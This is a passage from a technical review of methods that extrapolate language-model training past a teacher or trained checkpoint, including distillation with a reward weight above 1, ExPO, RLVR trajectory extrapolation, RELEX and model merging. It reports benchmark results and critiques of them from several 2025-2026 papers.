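(log q − log π) + (c − 1) · (log q − log π_ref)

The first part pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second keeps pushing the student even after it matches the teacher. In the three-token example with c = 1.25, the second part adds 0.75 to the credit for C, adds 0.17 to the credit for B, and subtracts 0.14 from the credit for A.

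In *Learning beyond Teacher* (February 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They used reinforcement learning to make two teachers, one trained on mathematics problems and the other on programming tasks. They then trained the original model towards each teacher, using seven reward weights from 0 to 1.5, and tested the resulting students on four mathematics and three coding benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

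| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student at c = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student at c = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Weight extrapolation | 45.8 | 61.0 |

The last row uses the method that Zheng and colleagues applied to the Tulu model. It did not beat either teacher's average here.

Accuracy and answer length rose steadily between c = 0 and c = 1. Accuracy peaked at c = 1.25. Yang and colleagues warn that c = 1.5 can make training unstable, and they attribute the instability to tokens whose log-ratios are far too large, as with token C. Answers kept getting longer as c increased, which they think may reflect a length bias in the implicit reward.

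The student's advantage could mean only that the teacher stopped training too soon. Yang and colleagues gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its average to 46.9, while the student reached 48.0 in 50 steps. Both procedures used 1,024 answers per step, but distillation used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of extrapolation from that of faster training. With teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's advantage in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, although its advantage in code was 1.2.

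The gain of 2.0 points is modest evidence on its own, because sampling randomness gives it a standard error of up to about 1.1 points and Yang and colleagues chose c = 1.25 using the same benchmarks. Later experiments with c fixed at 1.25 strengthen the evidence. When a 30-billion-parameter teacher trained two smaller students, extrapolation raised their averages from 23.1 to 25.4 and from 42.6 to 45.3, both still well below the teacher's 59.7.

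When c is above 1, the choice of reference model also matters. Yang and colleagues got better results for a small student when they used the teacher's earlier version as the reference instead of the student's. The difference between a large teacher and a small student combines what the teacher learned in reinforcement learning with everything else that separates the two models. Lin and colleagues deliberately degrade the reference model to lengthen the step. In their idealised model, if the degraded reference is as far below the original model as the teacher is above it, c = 1.25 has the same effect as c = 1.5 with the original model as the reference. Published values of c are therefore comparable only when they were used with comparable reference models.

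The theory also fits these teachers only loosely, because Yang and colleagues trained them with no KL penalty. The teachers therefore do not solve the penalised objective that makes a log-ratio equal to a reward. The formula for p_c is still correct, but a larger log-ratio is not guaranteed to mean a better answer.

### A different weight for every token

In August 2026, Sun, Ma and colleagues reran the experiment in *REOPD* and confirmed the gain in mathematics, with a score of 47.47% at c = 1.25 against 46.28% at c = 1. In code, c = 1.25 scored lower than c = 1 (61.72% against 62.55%), and the best fixed weight was c = 1.5, at 63.60%.

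Their alternative sets the weight from the data, as 1 + γ · w. For each sampled token, w depends on how closely the student and teacher agree. It is 1 when they give the token equal probability, about 0.5 when the teacher's probability is 10% higher, and almost zero when the teacher's is twice as high. γ applies to a whole batch and cannot exceed 1, so every weight lies between 1 and 2. γ increases when more of the extra reward is on tokens where the models agree, and decreases when the extra reward is large.

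This method scored 47.66% in mathematics and 63.45% in code. The improvement over the best fixed weight in mathematics was only seven more correct answers out of 3,840, so the main benefit is avoiding a separate search for each subject. Removing w cut the mathematics score to 43.39%, while removing the limit on γ cut it only to 47.16%. By the end of the mathematics run, γ had reached its limit and the average weight was about 1.85, well above the best fixed value. This higher weight apparently did not harm the student's performance because w had removed the extra reward wherever the two models disagreed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that w cannot detect cases where the student and teacher agree and are both wrong.

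### Extrapolating internal states instead

In *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues argue for extrapolating activations rather than output probabilities. They run the teacher and its earlier version on the student's text, record the activations h at every layer, and train the student to match c · h_teacher + (1 − c) · h_earlier.

Part of their argument concerns sampling noise. The usual update relies on the one token that the student happened to draw, and the extra credit for that token is c − 1 times its log-ratio. The variance of the extra part therefore grows with (c − 1)². Li and colleagues measured the variance of the whole credit as

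0.0096 − 0.0421(c − 1) + 0.153(c − 1)²

At c = 2 this is 12.6 times its value at c = 1. With activations, the target doesn't depend on which token the student draws next, so this source of noise disappears.

They compared the two methods at six settings, with one run each, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose teacher scored 55.3%.

| c | Accuracy, activations | Accuracy, probabilities | Correct format, probabilities |
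|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.2% | 50.2% | 92% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 52.9% | 85% |
| 1 | 54.3% | 52.9% | 81% |
| 1.25 | 55.4% | 49.9% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 52.3% | 50.5% | 84% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 46.2% | 64% |

Noise could explain the poor result at c = 2 but not the drop at 1.25. The measured formula puts the lowest variance near c = 1.14, and the variance at 1.25 is still about 10% lower than at c = 1. Formatting may have contributed to the drop at 1.25, since the grader looks for the final answer in a prescribed form.

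Across four pairs of models, with three training runs each, extrapolating probabilities at c = 1.25 always left the student scoring below its teacher. On Qwen3-4B, the student's score fell from 62.8% before any distillation to 48.8%. Plain distillation also lowered the score, to 59.2%, so extrapolation does not account for the whole drop. Li and colleagues used 16 answers per update, while Yang and colleagues used 1,024. The noisier updates that come from using fewer answers may explain much of the disagreement between the two papers.

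Extrapolating activations gave average scores slightly above the teacher's on all four pairs, but on three of them the margin was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Weak evidence suggests that the direction of the change matters. The learned direction scored 56.4%, compared with 55.0% for a random change of the same size and 54.5% for no change. The trained student also overshot its target of 1.25 times the teacher's change, moving 1.69 times as far along the learned direction in the final layer.

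### Limiting the distance directly

Fang and colleagues (November 2026) limit how far the target can move from the teacher at each token by capping the KL divergence between them, usually at 1. This cap is loose. In the three-token example, the target would reach about c = 2.3, with token C at 39%, before the cap stopped it. They also calculate the update from the teacher's 16 most likely tokens instead of one sampled token. This removes the noise that Li and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require activations.

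Their tests of the fixed weight gave mixed results. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student, the average mathematics score was 26.1% at c = 1, 32.1% at 1.25 and 23.3% at 2. With a larger teacher and student, extrapolation scored 33.8%, below the 38.9% for plain distillation. Their own method scored 47.2% on the smaller pair and 46.3% on the larger one, each from a single run.

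The cap explains only part of that improvement. On the smaller pair, removing every limit except a ceiling of 10,000 on the coefficient still gave 42.7%, compared with 34.2% for the same method without extrapolation. On the larger pair, raising the cap from 1 to 16 increased the score from 43.2% to 48.5%. Limiting the method to the teacher's 16 most likely tokens may already exclude many of the rare tokens that cause problems.

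### Why an answer key helps

These researchers could dispute whether a student had beaten its teacher because they had a measure that didn't depend on the implicit reward. A program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and unit tests check the code. These checks work the same way at c = 1 and c = 2. A student that collects reward by repeating a token with a huge log-ratio gets the problem wrong, so its score falls.

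The teachers' training also helps, because Yang and colleagues rewarded their teachers with 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the change the student extrapolates came from nearly the same criterion as the final test. An implicit reward learned from human preferences can also contain shortcuts such as length. Helpful replies and good summaries have no answer key, so Liu and colleagues had to rely on another model's preferences, which may share the reward's biases.

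Scoring against an answer key leaves a lot unmeasured. Longer answers don't lower a student's score in these tests unless it reaches the length limit, but they could make a chat assistant worse. Li and colleagues caution that their method trains towards internal states no model has produced, so the student's safety and calibration need separate evaluation. All four groups that trained language models at c = 1.25 or above reported only mathematics or code scores, which do not measure whether a student still refuses the requests its teacher refused.

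## Extending one weight difference past the trained model

A developer who has a model's weights from before and after training can extrapolate without training a student or running two models side by side. The result is an ordinary model of the same size, but there is no exact formula for its probabilities like the one for p_c.

### From task arithmetic to ExPO

Ilharco and colleagues proposed the general technique, task arithmetic, in 2022. Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, write the resulting model as

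θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each τ is a task vector, another name for a weight difference, measured from the shared starting model θ₀. Several task vectors can interfere with one another. With only one task vector, λ is the coefficient c.

Zheng and colleagues call the calculation they used on the Tulu model ExPO. They started by interpolating between the weights of a supervised model and its preference-trained successor, and the mixture's reward score usually fell between those of the two models. They then treated the preference-trained model as if it were a mixture of the supervised model and an unknown, better one. If the preference-trained model lies two-thirds of the way from the supervised model to the better one, the better model is at c = 1.5.

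Nothing guarantees that a better model exists there, so they add an argument from calculus. Let Ω(c) measure how well the model at c matches human preferences. For a small step past the trained model,

Ω(c) ≈ Ω(1) + (c − 1) · (slope of Ω at c = 1)

The step helps if moving along this line was still improving the model where preference training stopped. A model can score higher at c = 1 than at c = 0 and still get worse past c = 1. For example, the curve 50 + 25c − 15c² is 50 at c = 0 and 60 at c = 1, but it peaks at c = 0.83 and falls to 53.75 at c = 1.5.

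Zheng and colleagues expect the slope to be positive partly because the KL penalty stops training early. If training has found the best trade-off between average reward and β times the KL divergence, a small step in any direction changes both terms by the same amount. The slope of the reward along the line is therefore β times the slope of the KL divergence. The KL divergence is zero at the reference model and positive at the trained one, so it is normally still rising at c = 1, and when it is, the reward is too.

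This reasoning applies only to the proxy reward. If training has already passed the peak in gold reward, a further step raises the proxy reward but makes the answers worse. The approximation also assumes a small step, while c = 1.5 adds another half of the weight change from preference training.

### Twelve finished models and one unfinished one

Zheng and colleagues extrapolated twelve open models, including the Tulu model. The models had between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters and had been through several kinds of preference training. For each model, they chose c from the same five values, using a reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve. The length-corrected win rate rose for all twelve, by 0.3 to 4.5 points and by 2.1 on average. Uncorrected win rates rose by as much as 10.1 points, partly because the GPT-4 judge favours longer answers.

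Some of these gains are small enough to be noise. But if extrapolation had no effect, all twelve models would improve by chance only once in 4,096 tries. That figure treats the models as independent, which overstates the evidence, since three came from the Tulu family and three from another.

Zheng and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether training stops too early. They started with one supervised model, which had a length-corrected win rate of 8.7%, trained copies of it with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback's 61,000 comparisons, and then extrapolated each copy.

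| Share of data | Win rate after training | Win rate after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

Training on 20% of the data raised the supervised model's win rate by 4.2 points, and extrapolation raised it by another 8.4. The extrapolated model beat the fully trained model, even when that model was extrapolated too. Choosing c took 1,000 extra examples, but the unextrapolated models were still well behind when they were also trained on those examples.

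Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) later retitled the paper *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* and shifted its emphasis from improving finished models to saving training time. They describe the partly trained model as having had 20% of the training steps, and still report that, after extrapolation, it outperforms the fully trained one.

The largest gains in the table were in partly trained models, as the theory suggests, but the model trained on 40% of the data gained less than the fully trained one. Zheng and colleagues suspect the length shortcut is the cause, because a very small step past c = 1 made that model's answers much longer. This doesn't explain why the model trained on all the data did better. The table has only one model for each share of the data, so some of the difference may be chance.

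Varying the training on the same 20% of the data gave stronger evidence about length. A higher learning rate or more passes through the data made the model somewhat better at c = 1 but lowered its best score after extrapolation. Small steps again lengthened the answers with little gain in reward. Overtraining apparently put more of the length shortcut into the weight difference.

### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

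Zheng and colleagues also tried c from 1.1 to 1.5 on four pairs of models outside their intended use. None of the four improved.

The worst case was a pair of instruction-tuned Mistral models trained from different base models, where extrapolation easily led to collapse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of linear mode connectivity. Two trained networks have this property if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point often have it, but separately trained ones often don't, because each network may store the same skill in a different place.

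Two networks can behave identically and differ only in the order of their hidden units, yet extending the difference between their weights can change the output. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by the same weight again, and the network adds the two results. With weights of 1 and −1, the output is exactly x. Swapping the two units gives a second network with the same output. If we add c times the weight difference to the first network, so that c = 1 gives the second, the output is (2c − 1)² · x. This is zero at c = 0.5 and four times too large at c = 1.5.

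Linear mode connectivity concerns settings between the two models, so it cannot establish that any setting beyond them works. Shared ancestry doesn't guarantee linear mode connectivity, since the Qwen2.5 model and its coding version, discussed earlier, had a deep dip in accuracy between them.

Extrapolating from a Mistral base model through its instruction-tuned version also lowered the reward score. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because instruction tuning does not optimise for human preferences. Another likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning usually has no KL penalty, so it can run until the loss is close to its minimum along the line through the two models' weights. Any further step then overshoots that minimum.

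In each of the other two pairs, one of OpenChat models and one of Gemma models, both models came from the same base. Extrapolating from the older model past the newer one brought no benefit. Zheng and colleagues speculate that quality peaks somewhere between the two and is already falling at the newer model.

The arithmetic for sibling models suggests how that could happen. At c = 1.5, whatever both models learned stays at its trained strength, whatever only the newer model learned becomes 1.5 times as strong, and whatever only the older model learned gets a weight of −0.5. If the older model's separate training was useful, extrapolation removes some of its benefit. Contrastive weight steering deliberately does the same subtraction with siblings trained on opposite behaviours.

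### Stretching a task vector to three times its length

ExPO's main tests stop at c = 1.5. Yoshida and colleagues went as far as c = 3 with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each of eight image-classification tasks, including recognizing car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and measured each copy's accuracy as they scaled its task vector.

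Shrinking the vector kept accuracy close to that of the fine-tuned model over a broad range below c = 1, and sometimes raised it. Stretching the vector reduced accuracy, and at c = 3 all eight models did worse than CLIP without any fine-tuning. Untuned CLIP averaged 47.3% on these tasks, compared with 89.9% for the fine-tuned models. A larger version of CLIP behaved similarly.

Yoshida and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to distance from the starting model. Near that model, the network responds almost linearly to changes in its weights, and a shorter vector stays in that region. But distance cannot be the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned for the same number of steps at ten times the learning rate, the task vectors were five to seven times as long, which put these models further from the starting model than the stretched ones. The averages in their results imply that these models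 still kept most of their accuracy, scoring about 85% on their own tasks.

Training can change direction as it proceeds, because each update depends on the current model's errors. Extending the weight difference instead continues in the average direction of the training already done. The coefficient alone therefore does not indicate how far extrapolation can safely go, since that also depends on how straight the path of further training would have been.

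### How straight training is

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, measured how linearly each weight changes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and supplies the reward. They saved checkpoints throughout training, fitted a straight line to each weight's value against the number of training steps, and calculated R², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains.

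The median R² was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every RLVR run, across three training algorithms and seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It was 0.43 in a supervised fine-tuning run. Wang and colleagues count 13 settings, but their table lists 12 RLVR runs and the supervised run.

R² makes a path look straighter than it is. A random walk has no trend, yet its R² against time averages about 0.44, because it usually ends up some way from where it began. The supervised run was therefore about as straight as a random walk. Medians near 0.8 indicate a real trend in the RLVR runs, but with considerable wandering around it. The comparison with supervised training is also loose, since that run used a different model, a different task and a learning rate at least a hundred times as high as in any RLVR run.

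The models' outputs changed almost as steadily. Wang and colleagues tracked how the log-probability of every token in a fixed set of written solutions changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. The median R² across runs was between 0.73 and 0.84. For example, words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

This is surprising, because a layer multiplies its weights by inputs that are also changing. If both change linearly with the step t, the layer's output is

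(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔW · x₀ + W₀ · Δx) + t² · ΔW · Δx

In the layers Wang and colleagues examined, the t² term was very small, but it grows faster than the linear term. If it were 2% as large as the linear term at the last observed step, it would be 6% as large at three times that step.

### Whether noise straightens the path

Wang and colleagues attribute the straightness to noise in the training signal. RLVR credits every token in an answer according to whether the final result is correct, so it penalises a sound step in a failed solution and rewards a mistake that the model later recovers from. Over many answers, most of these errors cancel. The remaining signal favours patterns that are common in successful answers, and those patterns change slowly.

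Initial checks ruled out some simpler explanations. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. The paths also stayed straight with a learning rate ten times as high, with a simpler optimiser, and when training began from a base model with no supervised stage.

Removing the noise from RLVR would be the most direct test, but it would take far too many sampled answers. Wang and colleagues instead added noise to supervised training by randomly reversing the sign of the loss on some tokens. This raised the median R² from 0.43 to 0.58, and reversing the sign on whole sequences raised it to 0.57. Too much noise lowered it again. The result supports the explanation, but the added noise closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the supervised run and a typical RLVR run.

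Their theorem gives less support. It proves that the average update stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers at the start of training, as long as the model remains near its starting point. The proof has no term for noise in the updates, and more variation between successful answers loosens the bound.

### Predicting a later checkpoint

If weights change in a straight line during training, a developer can estimate later weights without training further. Wang and colleagues took the weights at steps 0 and 300 of a mathematics training run and extended the difference between them. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose until a predicted step of about 900 and then fell. That peak corresponds to c = 3, the coefficient at which every CLIP model had fallen below its starting point.

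The two results are compatible because c = 1 marks a different point in training in each. The CLIP models had finished training, so there was little reason to expect improvement beyond c = 1. The mathematics model was at an early checkpoint of a run that kept improving for hundreds of steps, and c = 3 is roughly where actual training would have taken it.

Wang and colleagues say accuracy falls beyond the peak because extrapolation multiplies errors in the estimated direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that each weight follows a steady trend plus a random walk. Tripling the change at step 300 triples both parts. Training to step 900 also triples the trend, but it increases the random part only about 1.7-fold, because the typical size of a random walk grows with the square root of time. The extrapolated model therefore has the same trend as the trained one but about 1.7 times as much random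 error.

Wang and colleagues also extrapolated token scores rather than weights, applying the combination formula from the previous section to two checkpoints of the same run. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one coding test was 46.7%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training. They suggest this method continues the early improvement while avoiding some of the instability of late training.

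### Returning to real training

Errors build up less if the developer remeasures the direction regularly. In what Wang and colleagues call periodic re-grounding, the developer trains the model normally for m steps, then extrapolates its weights n steps further at their average rate of change over those m steps, which takes almost no computation. Normal training then resumes from the new weights.

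The paper's most aggressive schedule uses m = 20 and n = 100, so each cycle applies a newly measured 20-step difference at c = 6. The model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 steps of real training, compared with 1,100 steps of ordinary training, for a reported 6.1-fold speedup. Covering the same distance by extending only the first 20-step difference would have required c = 54.

Real training corrects the extrapolation because the model has to write answers with its extrapolated weights. If the last extrapolation damaged an ability needed to solve the problems, more answers are wrong, the program gives them no reward, and the next 20 steps work to reverse the damage. The next extrapolation uses a direction that includes this correction, so in effect the fitted range moves forward with the model. Training corrects only what the reward measures, so damage to an unrelated ability could persist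 from cycle to cycle.

Raising the learning rate does not have the same effect. A tenfold increase lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 32%, because a higher learning rate enlarges every noisy update. Averaging the updates over 20 steps before enlarging them reduces the noise relative to the trend by a factor of about 4.5, if the noise is independent across steps.

The speedup depends heavily on the target accuracy. Reaching 40% was only 1.6 times faster, with 100 real steps in each cycle. Compared with ordinary training for the same number of real steps (between 200 and 1,200), periodic re-grounding raised average accuracy on the four tests by 1.0 to 2.1 points. All the mathematics scores rose, though one gain was negligible. Coding accuracy rose at two of the four training lengths and fell at the other two.

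### One direction for each weight matrix

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu et al., May 2026) presents RELEX, a method that tries to remove the noise before extrapolating. RELEX uses every checkpoint from a short initial window instead of only two. For each weight matrix, it uses singular value decomposition to find the one direction that accounts for most of the change during the window. It then measures how far each checkpoint has moved in that direction, fits a straight line to those distances and extends the line to a later step. It discards movement in all other directions.

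Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models on mathematics for 500 steps and found that this one direction preserved nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Movement along it was close to linear, with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices.

A random walk would produce similar statistics. If every weight changed at random, with no trend, the decomposition would still find a dominant direction, and movement along it would follow the rising quarter of a sine wave. A straight line fits that curve with an R² of 0.96. The dominant direction would also account for about 84% of the movement in the top five directions, close to the 81.4% that Wei and colleagues report for the matrix they show in detail. The accuracy of the resulting models is therefore much better evidence for the method than the straightness of the lines.

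RELEX's predictions were accurate at moderate distances. From the first 75 or 100 training steps, it predicted models that scored 71.6%, 85.6% and 87.4% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 71.5%, 85.5% and 88.5% after full training. ExPO, using the same share of training, reached 67.7%, 82.7% and 85.5%. However, the 75- and 100-step windows used for these results were also the ones that scored highest at step 500 on the same benchmark, so part of RELEX's advantage may come from the choice of window.

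Results further past the trained model were much less reliable. The table gives MATH accuracy in per cent for the shortest and longest windows Wei and colleagues tried.

| Model | Untrained | Trained, step 500 | 50-step window, step 500 | 50-step window, step 1,000 | 125-step window, step 500 | 125-step window, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
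| Qwen3-4B | 64.0 | 85.5 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 22.7 | 87.5 | 85.6 |

The paper's abstract describes continued improvement when extrapolating from a window of the first 50 steps to step 1,000, which is roughly c = 20. In the table, however, all three models score lower at step 1,000 than at step 500 with that window, and the largest model falls far below its untrained score. A longer window fixed the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but made it worse for the 4-billion-parameter model, which also ended below its starting point. At step 500, every entry in the table is within four points of full training, so a developer who tested only there would have had little warning of the later decline.

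The choice of curve mattered even more than the window. On the smallest model, with a 75-step window, Wei and colleagues replaced the straight line with a cubic, which can fit the observed checkpoints at least as closely. Accuracy was still 66.9% at step 100 but fell to 17.8% at step 200 and 0.2% at step 300. A small neural network trained to continue the path did about as well as the straight line.

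Wei and colleagues conclude that developers have to validate the window separately for each family of models. They suggest watching for drift in the dominant direction during training and choosing the window accordingly, but they have not yet tested this. Their experiments cover only one training algorithm and only mathematics benchmarks.

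## Merging several models at once

Developers often merge several models fine-tuned from the same starting model, such as one trained on mathematics and another on code, hoping to get both skills in one model. The combination itself was never trained, so it can fall outside the fitted range even when every coefficient is below 1.

A merge of two parents has two coefficients, c₁ and c₂. The starting model is at (0, 0), and the parents are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is at (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, where no model was trained. The merge at (0.8, 0.8) lies outside the triangle formed by the three trained models, even though both coefficients are below 1. If both parents learned the same change, this merge applies it at 1.6 times its original size. With twelve such parents at 0.8 each, the merge would apply it at 9.6 times its original size.

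### Averaging, adding and trimming

Averaging the weights of n parents gives each parent a coefficient of 1/n. Task arithmetic instead adds up the parents' changes to the base model's weights, usually with the same coefficient λ for every parent. TIES tries to remove conflicts between these changes before combining them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes TIES in three steps. The developer sets each parent's smallest changes to zero, finds the dominant sign of the changes to each weight and discards those with the opposite sign, then averages the rest, counting discarded changes as zero.

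The following example has two parents and two weights, and leaves out the first step of TIES.

| | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Parent A | +3 | +2 |
| Parent B | −2 | +2 |
| Average | +0.5 | +2 |
| Sum (λ = 1) | +1 | +4 |
| TIES | +1.5 | +2 |

Averaging nearly erases both changes to the first weight, because they have opposite signs, but keeps the parents' shared change to the second weight. Adding doubles the shared change, so the second weight overshoots as it would at c = 2 with a single parent. TIES leaves half of A's change to the first weight and none of B's. If each parent's skill depends on its own value of the first weight, none of these merges keeps both skills.

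Some developers extrapolate models before merging them. In *Extrapolation Merging*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) extrapolated two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run to between c = 1.1 and c = 1.5, then took a weighted average of the results. Across four starting models, this raised the average benchmark score by 0.5 to 3.2 points over the better checkpoint. They chose the coefficients on the same benchmarks. For the model that gained most, extrapolation alone accounted for 2.8 of the 3.2 points.

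### Merging models found in public

Hitit and colleagues took four starting models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested merging on twelve fine-tuned versions of each that people had shared online. Some of these versions specialised in subjects such as finance or mathematics, and a few had been modified to remove refusals. For each starting model, they merged random subsets of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, with 15 subsets of each size, and also merged all twelve. They compared each merged model's average accuracy on 16 benchmarks with the starting model's.

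| Parents merged | Task arithmetic: share that improved | Average change, points | TIES: share that improved | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 | 78% | +0.11 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 | 85% | +0.14 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 | 87% | +0.18 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 | 75% | +0.13 |

Only a quarter of the individual parents beat their starting model, so merging many of them helped, but only by about a point. The comparison between methods is less informative because Hitit and colleagues ran TIES at λ = 0.1, which limited how much it could improve the model. They chose that value because higher ones lowered accuracy. Two newer methods, which reshape the main directions of the weight changes, made the merges worse as the number of parents grew.

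They also report that, for three of the four starting models, merges of four or more parents usually beat the best single parent. However, this comparison is unreliable because, in their results, nine of the twelve Qwen3 4B parents score higher than the one they treat as the best.

Task arithmetic looked very stable with all twelve parents, as accuracy barely changed when λ rose from 0.1 to 1.9. Hitit and colleagues traced this to a setting in their merging software that divides the sum of the weight differences by the number of parents. The differences were also nearly perpendicular to one another, and some pointed partly in opposite directions. The average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 29% as long as each vector, so even at λ = 1.9 the merged model stayed close to its starting model.

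At λ = 10, accuracy dropped sharply, although each parent's coefficient was still only 10/12, or 0.83. When λ was not divided by the number of parents, accuracy fell quickly even within the usual range of λ. The apparent stability therefore came from making a small change, and is little evidence that the twelve parents' skills are compatible.

Parent models were easier to combine when their subjects were clearly separate. Hitit and colleagues merged three medical and three mathematical versions of Qwen3 8B, and the merged model performed almost as well in each subject as a merge of only that subject's three models.

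### When merges collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, compare the merged model with each parent on that parent's own task. Their merging loss is

(merged model's score / parent's score − 1) × 100%

A loss of −75% means the merged model has kept a quarter of the parent's score. The term "merging collapse" refers to a merge that fails to preserve its parents' abilities, but it has no numerical cutoff.

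Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and merged the eight versions of each model with five methods. With Qwen2.5 7B, plain averaging lowered accuracy only slightly, from 96.0% to 94.5%, at judging whether film reviews were positive. On WNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They also merged 25 random groups of eight public models fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. In about two-thirds of these groups, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%. Only one group kept performance on every task within 10% of the parent model's.

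Statistical tests linked the losses much more strongly to the task than to the merging method, but the method could still matter a great deal. DARE, which randomly drops some of each model's weight changes and scales up the rest, lost 62.6% on average with Qwen2.5 7B, while plain averaging lost 17.4%.

Cao and colleagues looked for a cause of the losses by merging all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen2.5 3B models. None of the four measures they tried of conflict between weight changes, including the share of weights that moved in opposite directions, correlated significantly with the losses. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations on the same inputs correlated with the losses for every merging method except DARE.

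Activations may be more informative than a count of conflicting weights because they show the combined effect of all the weight changes on real inputs. The count treats every conflict alike, including those that barely affect the task. A merged model also has only one activation vector for each input, so if the parents' vectors are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's vector must be at least Δ/2 from one of them.

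Cao and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem, but they assume that every weighted average of the parents has a low training loss. That assumption rules out the failure they want to explain. The correlation is also only a rough guide. In one Mistral group, the task with the least similar activations lost between 68% and 79%, depending on the method. Another task lost between 40% and 55%, although its similarity was typical of the group.

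### Predicting a collapse from the weights

In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether a merge will collapse before it is built. For each weight, they compute the variance of the parents' changes, which they call interference. This is the average squared change minus the square of the average change. In the two-weight example, interference is 6.5 − 0.25 = 6.25 for the first weight and 4 − 4 = 0 for the second.

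Suppose the K parents share a useful change and otherwise differ only by independent noise. The noise in their average then has a standard deviation of about √(I/K), where I is the mean interference. If the developer multiplies the average by λ before adding it to the starting model, the noise grows in proportion, which gives the score

λ · √(I/K)

In the example, I is 3.125, so the score at λ = 0.5 is 0.5 · √(3.125/2) = 0.625. Lee and colleagues normally use λ = 1/K and shrink longer weight differences to the length of the shortest. With two parents, neither coefficient c exceeds 0.25, but some of these merges still collapse.

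A merge counted as destructive if its average on six benchmarks fell more than 10 points below the starting model's, or if it became very poor at predicting ordinary text. Of 22 merges, seven were destructive and fifteen were harmless. A threshold of 0.0019 on the score flagged five of the destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

With the threshold fixed, they predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them, and twelve predictions were correct. Nine of the merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. The score identified three of the five destructive merges, with no false alarms.

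Lee and colleagues built one of those three pairs themselves. They continued training two copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B, one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. When each copy had trained on a billion tokens, merging them did no harm. They then trained both copies for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each copy became better at predicting its own kind of text, but the merged model now scored 20.3 points below the starting model.

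One of the two missed merges combined the Qwen2.5 coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. These parents share most of their change from the starting model, so their variance is small, but the merge scored 39.3 against the starting model's 68.1. It applied about half of the shared change, close to the c = 0.4 at which the mixture of Qwen2.5 and its coding version failed in *Task Vector Descent*. The merge probably failed because of a problem on the path from the starting model to the coding model, which a measure of disagreement between parents cannot detect.

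Four of the five flagged merges also included a Qwen2.5 coding model, so the score may mainly detect parent models whose weights moved unusually far from the base model. The overall size of the weight changes separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as the variance did. Sign conflict, which TIES tries to remove, tended to be lower in the destructive merges than in the harmless ones, the opposite of what would be expected if it caused the damage.

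### Repairing a flagged merge

Lee and colleagues' repair method, PRISM, averages the parents' changes and then moves each weight's average change towards zero by

t = σ · √(2 log n)

Changes smaller than a threshold t become zero. In a layer with 100 million merged weights, t is about 6σ, where σ is the square root of the layer's mean interference, so very few changes remain. A separate rule lowers t where necessary to keep about 0.1% of the weights.

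The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks for the five flagged merges.

| Parents | Starting model | Plain average | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B: Japanese and biomedical | 56.1 | 35.8 | 55.9 |
| 1.5B: mathematics and code | 56.3 | 37.1 | 55.8 |
| 7B: mathematics and code | 68.0 | 49.5 | 67.8 |
| 7B: reasoning and code | 68.1 | 49.7 | 67.7 |
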